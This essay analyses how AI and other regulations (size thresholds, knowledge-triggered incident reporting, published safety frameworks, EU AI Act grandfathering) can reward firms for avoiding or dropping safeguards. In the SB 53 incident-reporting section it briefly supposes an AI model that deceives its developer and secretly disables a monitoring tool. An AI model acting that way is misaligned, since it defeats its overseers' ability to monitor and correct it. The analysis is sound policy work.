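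Other laws cover part of the gap. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. That may deter a company from selling an assistant with its safeguards removed, but it will not deter an anonymous person who uploads such a model for free.

US laws produce much the same result through their definitions of a developer. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, so someone who spends $200 modifying another company's frontier model does not qualify. The FRONTIER Act's definition is less explicit about whose computation counts, but it also refers to an entity that trained a model "using" the required amount.

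### Companies that stay small

None of these AI thresholds has been in force long enough to show how developers respond. Evidence from two of the best-studied older size thresholds suggests that some firms limit their size to stay exempt.

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and error in its accounts, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly delayed the requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by managers and other insiders.

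In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) looked for signs that companies kept their float down to stay under $75 million. Companies with an incentive to do so invested less than control companies, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to hold down a share price.

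A struggling company might invest little, announce bad news and be worth less than $75 million even without the rule. The control group accounts for this only to the extent that its companies resemble those near the threshold. Weak business alone is a less likely explanation for the fall in outsiders' shareholdings, so the overall pattern is fair evidence that some managers were avoiding the audit.

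These companies qualified by staying smaller than they might have been. They had never had the audit, so they did not remove an existing safeguard. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer that trains a slightly smaller model. The exemption still had a downside for investors. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office found that exempt companies had generally corrected their published accounts more often than companies required to have the audit. Some of that difference could be due to size, since small companies have fewer accountants.

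Many French labour laws have applied to firms with 50 or more employees. A firm that reached 50 had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and draw up a plan before large-scale redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. It reports roughly 400 manufacturing firms with 49 employees in one year and only about 160 with 50. Without a threshold, the two numbers should be almost the same.

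Garicano and his colleagues then estimated how firm sizes would have been distributed without the rules, and what cost would produce the observed gap. They found that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for firms above the line. They put the loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fall freely, and at 1.3% if they could. The gap at 50 employees is visible in the raw data, but the estimates of national losses depend on the model, and they vary widely with its assumption about wages.

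Researchers also disagree about what the gap consists of. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, compared administrative sources and argued that many firms had more staff than they reported. If so, the threshold did less economic damage than it seemed, because those firms grew and hid it, but their workers still had no health and safety committee.

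The same distinction applies to the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold. A developer could avoid the audit by cutting its evaluation work, which removes a safeguard, or by recording the same work as customer support, which keeps it. The second is illegal if the label is false, but it does less harm. Either response would make developers cluster just below the threshold, and counting them would not show which response they had chosen. Researchers who measure this bunching therefore need some evidence of what firms changed.

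### Raising the line for mid-sized banks

Size thresholds can also do harm when nobody games them. After the 2008 financial crisis, US banks with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter rules on capital, liquidity and stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope in a severe downturn. A May 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve placed most banks between those two figures in a category with lighter rules.

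Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, published that April, was led by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. It attributed the problem first to the bank's managers, who, among other mistakes, had removed hedges against rising interest rates. It also found that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision had made the problem worse. Under the pre-2019 rules, the bank would have had to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. The review calculated that the bank would have been about 9% short of the requirement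 in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

This is weaker evidence against the exemption than it might seem. A shortfall of that size would have forced the bank to act months earlier, but a requirement built around 30 days of stress might not have saved it from losing over $40 billion in one day. The review acknowledged that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. Supervisors had also identified some of the bank's weaknesses under the rules that did apply, but had been slow to make it fix them. The bank's managers did remove a safeguard, the hedges, but they did it for short-term profit. They did not need to remove the hedges to stay in the lighter category, which depended mainly on the bank's size.

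The bank's case is more useful for AI as evidence about timing. The bank tripled in size in two years, but the rules gave growing banks so long to adjust that it would not have faced the Federal Reserve's full stress test until 2024. AI developers can grow faster than banks, and SB 53 has a similar weakness because it relies on the previous year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act handles growth better because it checks a developer's size every month and, once the Act has been in force for a year, gives a newly large developer only 90 days to publish its framework.

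### Hazardous work in small firms

Sometimes the size threshold comes from the limit on what a firm can pay in damages. A company's owners normally lose no more than they invested, so a firm with few assets can cause damage that nobody will compensate. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

Suppose an activity has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a $1 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $5 million, so the precaution is worth taking. A company that could pay the full damages would take it. A firm with only $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $50,000, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. A large company might therefore save money by hiring a small firm instead of doing the work itself.

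Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested this idea in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They studied US industries between 1967 and 1980, when courts made it easier for people with slow-developing diseases to sue. They measured hazard by workers' exposure to carcinogens. Small companies became more common in the more hazardous industries, and Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20%.

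The study compares industries, so anything else that differed between hazardous and safer industries could explain part of the result. New technology may have suited small firms in some industries, and a firm that specialises in handling dangerous chemicals may do it more safely than a large manufacturer. The study also counts firms rather than injuries, so it supports the claim that hazardous work moved towards firms that couldn't pay, but doesn't show how much more harm followed.

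A size exemption can reinforce this tendency, because it removes the public duty from the same firms that lawsuits deter least. A large AI company that wanted to avoid an audit could let an independent startup train and release a risky model, then pay to use it. Affiliate rules are meant to prevent such arrangements, but California's would cover only a startup that the company controlled, not one that it merely funded and bought from. The cost of training limits this strategy for frontier models, since a firm that can pay for such a run has substantial assets. The strategy is more realistic for fine-tuning and selling AI services, which a firm with very little money can do.

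### When small developers deserve lighter duties

The main argument for exempting small firms is that compliance has a large fixed cost. Sarbanes-Oxley again provides evidence. Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of the $75 million line and found that the requirement made companies report earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended. It also imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Market value leaves out any benefit to people other than shareholders, but shareholders were the people the law was meant to protect.

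IBM and Meta made a similar argument about AI in New York, saying that the original RAISE bill would place unworkable burdens on small developers, according to PYMNTS. Assemblyman Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, answered that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million on training frontier models.

Bores's answer has some force for any law with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would take about 69 million hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and at $2 an hour it would cost nearly $140 million. Newer chips make the same run cheaper, but even a "small" frontier developer is a company that can raise a great deal of money. Complying with the EU AI Act can cost €400,000, which would be well under 1% of the cost of the run. The fixed-cost argument is much stronger for the EU's rules on high-risk systems, which cover a ten-person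 firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants.

Which duties a small developer escapes also matters. A yearly audit of management procedures is a recurring expense and may reveal little about a company with one model and 60 employees, while a duty to report serious incidents costs almost nothing until one occurs. The FRONTIER Act's July text reflects this difference by requiring every frontier developer to report incidents but only the larger ones to be audited. It is harder to decide whether small developers should be exempt from testing their models for dangerous capabilities. Testing can be expensive, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when its developer has only $40 million in revenue.

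## Duties that depend on what a developer knows or promises

Under most AI laws, a developer has to report a serious incident only after finding out about it. Duties that begin only once an actor knows of a risk, an incident or a dangerous user have a "knowledge trigger". A developer that doesn't look for problems may therefore never have anything to report. Other duties depend on what a developer has said about itself in a safety framework or an advertisement, and the developer can reduce these duties by promising less.

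### When looking costs more than it saves

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, worked out when a penalty discourages a company from looking for wrongdoing. They considered a company that pays a fixed fine for every employee offence the authorities detect, however careful it has been. Monitoring lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some offences, because employees are more likely to get caught. But it also raises them, because the authorities are more likely to find out about the offences that still happen. For example, a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls prevents some fraud, but the authorities can demand the recordings and use them as evidence of the fraud that remains.

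The table gives their two numerical examples, where F is the fine for each detected offence.

| | Offences | Chance of detecting each | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 1/5 | F |
| Monitoring that deters a little | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5F |
| Monitoring that deters more | 2 | 1/3 | 0.67F |

In the middle row, monitoring prevents two out of five offences but raises the company's expected fines by half, not counting the cost of the monitoring. The increase grows with the size of the fine, from $500,000 when the fine is $1 million to $5 million when it is $10 million. Monitoring lowers expected fines only if it cuts the number of offences by a larger factor than it raises the chance of detection.

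The bottom row meets that condition, but the company still gains too little from monitoring. Suppose each offence does $1 million of harm and the fine is $3 million, to make up for the two offences in three that go undetected. Monitoring saves the company $1 million in expected fines and prevents $3 million of harm to the public. If monitoring costs $2 million, the company won't do it, although the public would benefit.

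The problem disappears if the penalty depends on whether the company monitored. If a company that monitors properly owes no fine, it pays only for the monitoring, so a large enough fine on companies that don't makes monitoring the cheaper choice. Courts then have to decide what proper monitoring is, which is hard when each company needs a different system. But Arlen and Kraakman thought that even a badly specified duty would produce some monitoring, whereas a fixed fine might produce none.

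The example doesn't fit AI exactly. The offenders are mostly a developer's users, or sometimes the model, and reporting laws generally penalise a failure to report rather than the incident itself. But F can also stand for the consequences of a report, such as an investigation, lawsuits and bad publicity. Developers also have other reasons to monitor, because the same logs help them find faults and catch customers who don't pay. The perverse incentive therefore matters mainly for monitoring that has no commercial use.

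### Prodigy and CompuServe

In the early 1990s, American courts had to decide who was responsible for defamatory messages on the first commercial online services. Defamation law distinguished publishers, such as newspapers, from distributors, such as bookshops. A publisher could be liable for any defamatory statement it printed, but a distributor could be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the material it sold was defamatory.

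CompuServe gave its subscribers access to *Rumorville USA*, a daily newsletter about journalism that an outside company wrote and uploaded without CompuServe reviewing it first. Cubby, which was developing a rival to the newsletter, sued CompuServe over allegedly false statements in it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favour, because nobody had shown that it knew or should have known about the statements. The court compared CompuServe to "a public library, book store, or newsstand", as quoted by the Digital Media Law Project.

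Prodigy took more care than CompuServe. It presented itself as a service for families, published guidelines for users, screened messages for offensive language with software, and appointed "Board Leaders" to enforce the guidelines. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud. Stratton Oakmont sued, and in May 1995 a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher, even though, according to Samson's summary, its controls were far from comprehensive. In the opinion, reproduced by Issues in Internet Law, the court wrote that Prodigy's choice to exercise editorial control "has opened it up to a greater liability than CompuServe".

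If Prodigy had dropped its guidelines, its software and its Board Leaders, it would have become a distributor and would not have been liable for messages it knew nothing about. Yet the same messages would have reached the same subscribers. The judge considered this objection and replied that the market would compensate a service for its extra control and the resulting liability. He may have been right about Prodigy, which moderated because it expected families to value a cleaner service. His reply is less convincing for a service whose customers valued moderation only slightly.

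The case illustrates a bad incentive more clearly than it shows that services responded to it. The ruling settled Prodigy's legal status but not whether it owed damages, and Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after an apology, according to headlines collected by the Digital Media Law Project. Prodigy also said it had already changed its methods before the ruling, some time after 1993. Congress reversed the rule within nine months, too soon for anyone to learn whether other services would stop moderating.

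In Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, Congress let online services look for bad messages without becoming liable for those they missed. Under one clause, courts may not treat a service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Another clause protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court extended the protection, holding that a service was not liable even after a victim had told it about a defamatory post. The court reasoned, much as Arlen and Kraakman had, that if knowledge created liability, a service that investigated its users' messages would only increase its own liability. The ruling removed that penalty for investigating, but also removed the legal pressure to act on what a service found.

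Section 230 may not give AI developers the same protection, because a chatbot generates its own answers and the law covers only information from someone else. Courts have not settled the question, which prompted Quartz (2026) to retell the Prodigy case.

### Chemicals that nobody had tested

Ignorance protected chemical manufacturers for much longer. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require a company to test a chemical only after writing a formal rule. To justify the rule, the agency had to find that existing data were insufficient and that either the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or its production and human exposure to it were substantial. The best evidence of risk would usually have come from the tests the agency wanted to require.

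The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the agency had used this power for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. A manufacturer had to notify the agency 90 days before producing a new chemical, and could begin production if the agency did not act in time. The manufacturer had to hand over the data it had but did not have to generate new data, and only about 15% of the notices included health or safety tests.

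Another clause required a company to tell the agency immediately if it obtained information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presented a substantial risk. Suppose two companies sell almost identical solvents, and only one pays for a cancer study. If the study finds tumours in rats, that company has to report them, which gives the agency grounds to demand more tests, while the other company has nothing to report.

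Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, showed how private lawsuits add to the incentive to remain ignorant. A person who falls ill normally has to prove that a particular product caused the illness, which is very difficult if nobody has studied the product. A manufacturer that does no research therefore saves money and is harder to sue. Wagner proposed making manufacturers liable for skipping basic safety tests, without requiring the victim to prove causation. One objection is that manufacturers would sometimes pay for illnesses they had not caused. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner again argued for using liability to make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know.

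Tests are expensive, and many manufacturers may have seen no reason to pay for them, so the missing tests don't prove that companies were avoiding knowledge. Other companies had studied the risks but not reported them. When the EPA offered these companies capped penalties in the early 1990s, they handed over more than 10,000 overdue studies and reports. Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public* summarises a 2004 article in which Wagner argued that companies with a lot at stake also spend money on discrediting other people's research.

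The European Union reversed the incentive with a regulation called REACH, in force since 2007. Under its central rule, headed "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data before it can legally sell the substance. The regulation requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

REACH ensures that a file exists, but not that it is adequate. In 2018, German government scientists found that about a third of the files they checked for high-volume substances failed to meet the requirements. The tonnage bands also create notches, as AI rules based on size do.

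The US took a middle course when it reformed its chemicals law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk, if it needs the information to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before production begins, and must restrict the chemical if the information is insufficient. The law still doesn't require every manufacturer to submit a standard set of tests, but a manufacturer can no longer expect missing data to count in its favour.

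The FRONTIER Act's July text required the smallest frontier developers to disclose any risk assessments they conducted, but did not require them to conduct one. That approach resembled the 1976 law, while a duty to test every frontier model before release would be closer to REACH.

### Incident reports that begin with discovery

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

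- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Developers can do little to avoid learning about the first three, because victims, police or journalists will notice the harm. The last may leave no trace outside the developer's own logs. Suppose two developers use equally deceptive models to write their internal software. One stores a record of everything its model does and pays staff to review it. The staff find that the model has been disabling a monitoring tool, and the developer has to report this. The other deletes its records after a day and never learns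 that its model has been doing the same.

A developer probably gains little by not looking here. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the state publishes only anonymised summaries, so a report alone shouldn't cause a scandal. The developer also badly needs to know if its software engineer is sabotaging its tools. The incentive not to look would be stronger if reports were public or automatically led to an inspection.

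A developer might also find something worrying and avoid reaching a conclusion about it. Under New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, a 72-hour reporting deadline started when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. A manager therefore could not delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished. But the deadline would not have started for a developer that never collected the facts.

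Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid knowledge as though they had it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that this doctrine, known as wilful blindness, applies only if a person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A developer that emails staff to stop reading a system's logs because of what they might find could meet both conditions, but one that never set up logs would rarely meet either.

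The EU AI Act addresses the problem more directly by requiring providers to look for problems as well as report them. Providers of high-risk systems must actively and systematically collect data on how their products perform in use, and providers of models with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents and report them. SB 53 comes closest to this in requiring large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers below the law's revenue threshold do not have to provide this description. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, which helps the state learn what a company already knows but does not help when the company has chosen not to investigate.

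### Crashes that manufacturers do not see

US regulators have used a knowledge trigger for automated vehicles since 2021. That year, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been active in the 30 seconds before the crash. The duty begins when a manufacturer has notice of a crash, which can come from a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The manufacturer can't wait to report until it has verified the facts.

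However, the order does not require manufacturers to fit cars with telemetry, the equipment that sends data from a car to its maker. A manufacturer with good telemetry can learn within minutes that a car has crashed and whether its driver-assistance system was on. A manufacturer without it may never hear about the crash, or may hear from an owner who doesn't remember whether the system was on.

The agency published its first figures in June 2022, covering a little over ten months. Of 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance, 273 were in Teslas and 90 in Hondas. Tesla had about 830,000 cars with such systems on American roads, and Honda about 6 million. Tesla therefore reported roughly 33 crashes per 100,000 cars, more than twenty times Honda's rate of 1.5.

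NHTSA warned against reading such figures as a safety ranking, partly because some manufacturers have much better access to crash data than others. Tesla drivers may also have used their systems for more miles or in more difficult conditions, so telemetry probably accounts for only part of the gap. But differences in telemetry could still reverse a comparison. If one manufacturer learns of 90% of its crashes and another learns of 10%, the second could have three times as many crashes and report a third as many.

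No carmaker is publicly known to have removed telemetry to avoid reporting. Telemetry helps carmakers diagnose faults and improve the driving software, and these commercial uses seem to outweigh the embarrassment of a high crash count. The risk that carmakers will remove it is greater if regulators or insurers start to act on the raw counts. This risk hardly applies to driverless taxis, because their operators watch the vehicles constantly and would notice a crash anyway.

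### Reporting dangerous users

A duty triggered by what a developer knows is hardest to design when the developer would have to report a person. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for misuse related to violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because the case did not meet its internal criteria for a referral (The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026)). On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

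On February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister. According to The Star, OpenAI would have referred the attacker's banned account to the police under its revised protocol. The company had also found a second account the attacker had opened despite the ban. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return and give Canadian police a direct point of contact (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026).

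In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges members of the safety team recommended contacting the police, and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it.

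OpenAI could have warned the police only because it scanned conversations for violence. Without scanning, there would have been no flag, ban or internal argument to cite in a lawsuit. British Columbia would have had to argue that OpenAI should have been scanning, which is usually harder than showing that it ignored a warning. A competitor's lawyers could wrongly conclude from the case that it is safer not to scan. They would also have to consider how a jury and the public would treat a company that chose not to scan.

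US law requires an online service that learns of child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, but expressly does not require the service to search for it. In 2023 Facebook sent 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267. The two companies run very different services, and people share far more pictures publicly on Facebook, but Apple had also dropped a plan to scan customers' photos after objections about privacy. Facebook's total shows that a company may search on a huge scale without a legal duty to do so.

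American legislators had a constitutional reason not to require companies to search. If the government compels a company to search, courts may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude what it finds from a criminal trial. Adding a duty to search therefore may not produce more convictions.

Scanning also produces mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and a scanner catches 99% of the planners while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 real planners and about 100,000 innocent people, including novelists and frightened teenagers. Human reviewers could remove most of the errors, but a law that punished every missed warning would push companies to send doubtful cases to the police. This is the best argument for a high threshold for referrals, such as the "imminent and credible" risk mentioned in O'Leary's letter,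 but it is not an argument against scanning.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It treats looking differently in three of its duties:

| Duty in Bill C-34 | What starts it | Does the operator have to look? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot must interrupt a user who voices an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, or themselves, and direct them to a human crisis service | The user's words | Yes, in effect |
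| An operator must describe any protocols for alerting the police to serious risks, and disclose how often it does so | The existence of a protocol | No |
| A social media service must block child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent | The operator identifies the material, or a user flags it | No |

The crisis duty is the best designed of these. It applies to what the user has written, whether or not the operator has noticed, so an operator that doesn't check will break the rule without knowing it. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the duty as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge, although interrupting the conversation would not have alerted the police.

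The bill requires operators only to be open about how they handle alerting the police. Government of Canada (2026) describes this as being transparent about reporting thresholds in crisis situations, and DLA Piper contrasts it with a duty to report. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), operators must describe "any" protocols, so an operator without one would apparently have little to describe and would publish a count of zero referrals. An operator that looked hard for cases to refer might publish 400. As with crash reports, the more careful company could look like the more dangerous one.

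The blocking duty has the same weakness as the American law. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), the bill expressly exempts social media services from searching proactively for the material.

Bill C-34 could still change. By December 5, a House of Commons committee had almost finished hearing witnesses and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney had promised that Parliament would take up AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general separately asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

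The PAUSE Act, a California proposal, would require operators of companion chatbots to monitor conversations for "credible crisis expressions" and to have a policy that includes notifying appropriate contacts or authorities, according to an April summary from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The California State Assembly's analysis defines these expressions as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. Under such a rule, an operator that switched off monitoring would break the law instead of ending a duty. The rule would not help when someone runs an open-weight model at home, because there is no operator to do the monitoring.

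### Holding developers to their own promises

Canada's proposal would also make operators publish their safety plans, and DLA Piper warns that these could become a roadmap for enforcement or class actions if the measures prove inadequate. That gives operators a reason to promise little. For example, a promise to alert the police within an hour of any credible threat is more useful to the public than a promise to escalate cases "where appropriate", but it is also much easier to break.

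SB 53 creates the same incentive in California. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose two developers each spend three weeks testing a new model for hacking skills. One framework promises at least four weeks of testing, and the other promises testing "of appropriate length". Only the first developer has broken the law, although both took the same care. It could have avoided the violation by leaving the four-week minimum out of its framework.

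A specific promise about testing lets outsiders check what the developer does, and makes it harder for managers to shorten the tests when a rival is about to release a model. If the developer replaces "four weeks" of testing with "appropriate length" in its promise, it can later cut testing to one week without breaking that promise. A promise is still not quite a safeguard, since a developer can test thoroughly without making one.

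In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The ambiguity probably wasn't deliberate, because OpenAI had written the framework before SB 53 became law, but it gave the company a defence that clearer wording would have removed.

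SB 53 also lets a developer start with a specific promise and weaken it later, provided that it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. This at least makes the change visible. The financial incentive to be vague is modest too. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the law treats as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Many developers also want to show customers and regulators that they are careful, and a detailed framework does that better than a vague one.

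Marketing claims create liability in a similar way. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI defends its record and calls its protections for young people "industry-leading". A company that sold an equally dangerous chatbot without mentioning safety would be less exposed to this allegation.

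Punishing false claims is still worthwhile, because parents may rely on them. An accurate, specific claim should be legally safe to make. A developer that tests its age check, finds that it blocks 95% of children under 13 and publishes that figure with the date has not misled anyone. Courts often dismiss statements such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, or sales talk too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on. Developers face the most risk from claims that are definite enough to check but might stop being true, such as "our chatbot does not discuss self-harm with minors". These are also the commitments that the public would most like developers to keep.

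Minimum content rules limit how vague a framework can be. SB 53 lists ten subjects that each large developer must address, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally. A developer that leaves one out breaks the law, however cautious the rest of the document is. But the law does not specify how low a threshold must be or how long a test must last, so a developer can cover all ten subjects and commit to very little. Illinois SB 3261 requires developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. This duty is stronger in this respect because it applies whatever the developer has promised.

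General negligence law is a second limit on how far a developer can avoid liability by promising nothing or remaining ignorant of a danger. It requires reasonable care from people whose conduct could injure others, whether or not they have promised it. The classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned a failure to seek information. Two tugboats towing coal barges sailed into a storm, and the barges sank. A working radio would have picked up the weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied one at the time. The court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could be negligent for failing to monitor for planned violence, even if it had promised nothing and its competitors didn't monitor either.

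Negligence law is a weaker remedy for AI than it was in the tugboat case, where everyone knew that the barges had sunk in a storm and that the weather service had broadcast a warning. A person injured by a chatbot's user has to show what the chatbot told the user and that monitoring would probably have prevented the attack. That may be impossible if the company kept no logs. Wagner makes the same point about untested chemicals. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but generally not for never having collected any.

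## Exemptions for older systems and disclaimed purposes

A product can also be exempt because it came out before a cut-off date, or because its maker says it is not meant for a regulated use. Leaving existing products under older, weaker rules is called grandfathering. Grandfathering rarely rewards a company for removing a safeguard and more often penalises it for adding one, because a product that changes too much loses its exemption. To find this effect, a reviewer has to reverse the usual test by adding one safeguard, keeping the product's capability, users and use the same, and checking whether a duty begins.

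### Cut-off dates in the EU AI Act

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the Act's dates.

| What the provider supplies | Cut-off date for the exemption | When the exemption ends |
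|---|---|---|
| A system for a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 | When the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 | When the design changes significantly |
| A high-risk system intended for public authorities | The same two dates | August 2, 2030 at the latest |
| A component of certain large EU databases, such as the one for visas | August 2, 2027 | December 31, 2030 |
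| A general-purpose model | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| A system that generates text, images, audio or video (duty to mark its output) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The original cut-off for high-risk systems was August 2, 2026. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a good reason to give everyone more time, but it doesn't explain why a system released during the delay should stay exempt indefinitely. The last four rows don't have this problem because each has a final deadline.

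Only the first unit has to reach the market in time. According to the omnibus's preamble, a provider can go on selling units of the same "type and model" without additional obligations, provided the design stays the same. Grandfathering therefore gives companies a reason to hurry, and it can reward them for dropping a safeguard. Suppose a company plans to launch a recruitment tool in February 2028, after three more months of testing. If it skips those tests and launches in November 2027, the tool is exempt for as long as its design stays the same.

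### Whether to upgrade

Suppose that since 2026 a company has sold software that ranks job applicants. In August 2028 it discovers that the software underrates people who have taken career breaks. Switching to a newer underlying model would fix this. It would cost €100,000 and bring in €300,000 from customers who would otherwise leave, so without the Act the company would upgrade and gain €200,000.

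With the exemption at stake, the company upgrades only if

B > U + pC,

where B is what it gains from the upgrade, U is what the upgrade costs, C is the cost of complying with the high-risk duties, and p is the probability that the upgrade counts as a significant change. If C is €400,000, the top of the range that Yew and colleagues cite, the company upgrades only if p is below 50%. If its lawyers put p at 70%, the expected cost is €380,000 and the fault stays in the software.

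The Act gives lawyers little guidance on what counts as a significant change. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the term is "equivalent in substance" to a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's initial conformity assessment (the check that it meets the high-risk requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But an exempt system usually hasn't had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no initial assessment to compare the change against.

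*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats replacing the underlying model as one of the unclear cases. It also proposes a list of changes that might alter a system's risk profile, for regulators to use in guidance, including reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds. The list doesn't distinguish between strengthening these safeguards and weakening them. Older EU guidance on product safety is more helpful to a company that wants to fix a fault. As CERRE summarises it, a modification is substantial if it makes a product more dangerous, or dangerous in a new way, so that the product needs extra protection. Under that reading, a change that only makes the ranking fairer would probably leave the exemption intact.

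Losing the exemption also costs more than an ordinary reassessment. The same guidance lets a manufacturer reuse earlier tests for anything a modification does not affect, but the provider of an exempt system may have no earlier tests to reuse.

The decision changes if the software is intended for public authorities, because the company then has to comply by August 2030 anyway. Upgrading in 2028 only brings the compliance cost forward by two years, which at 5% interest costs about €37,000. The upgrade is then worthwhile even if it is certain to end the exemption.

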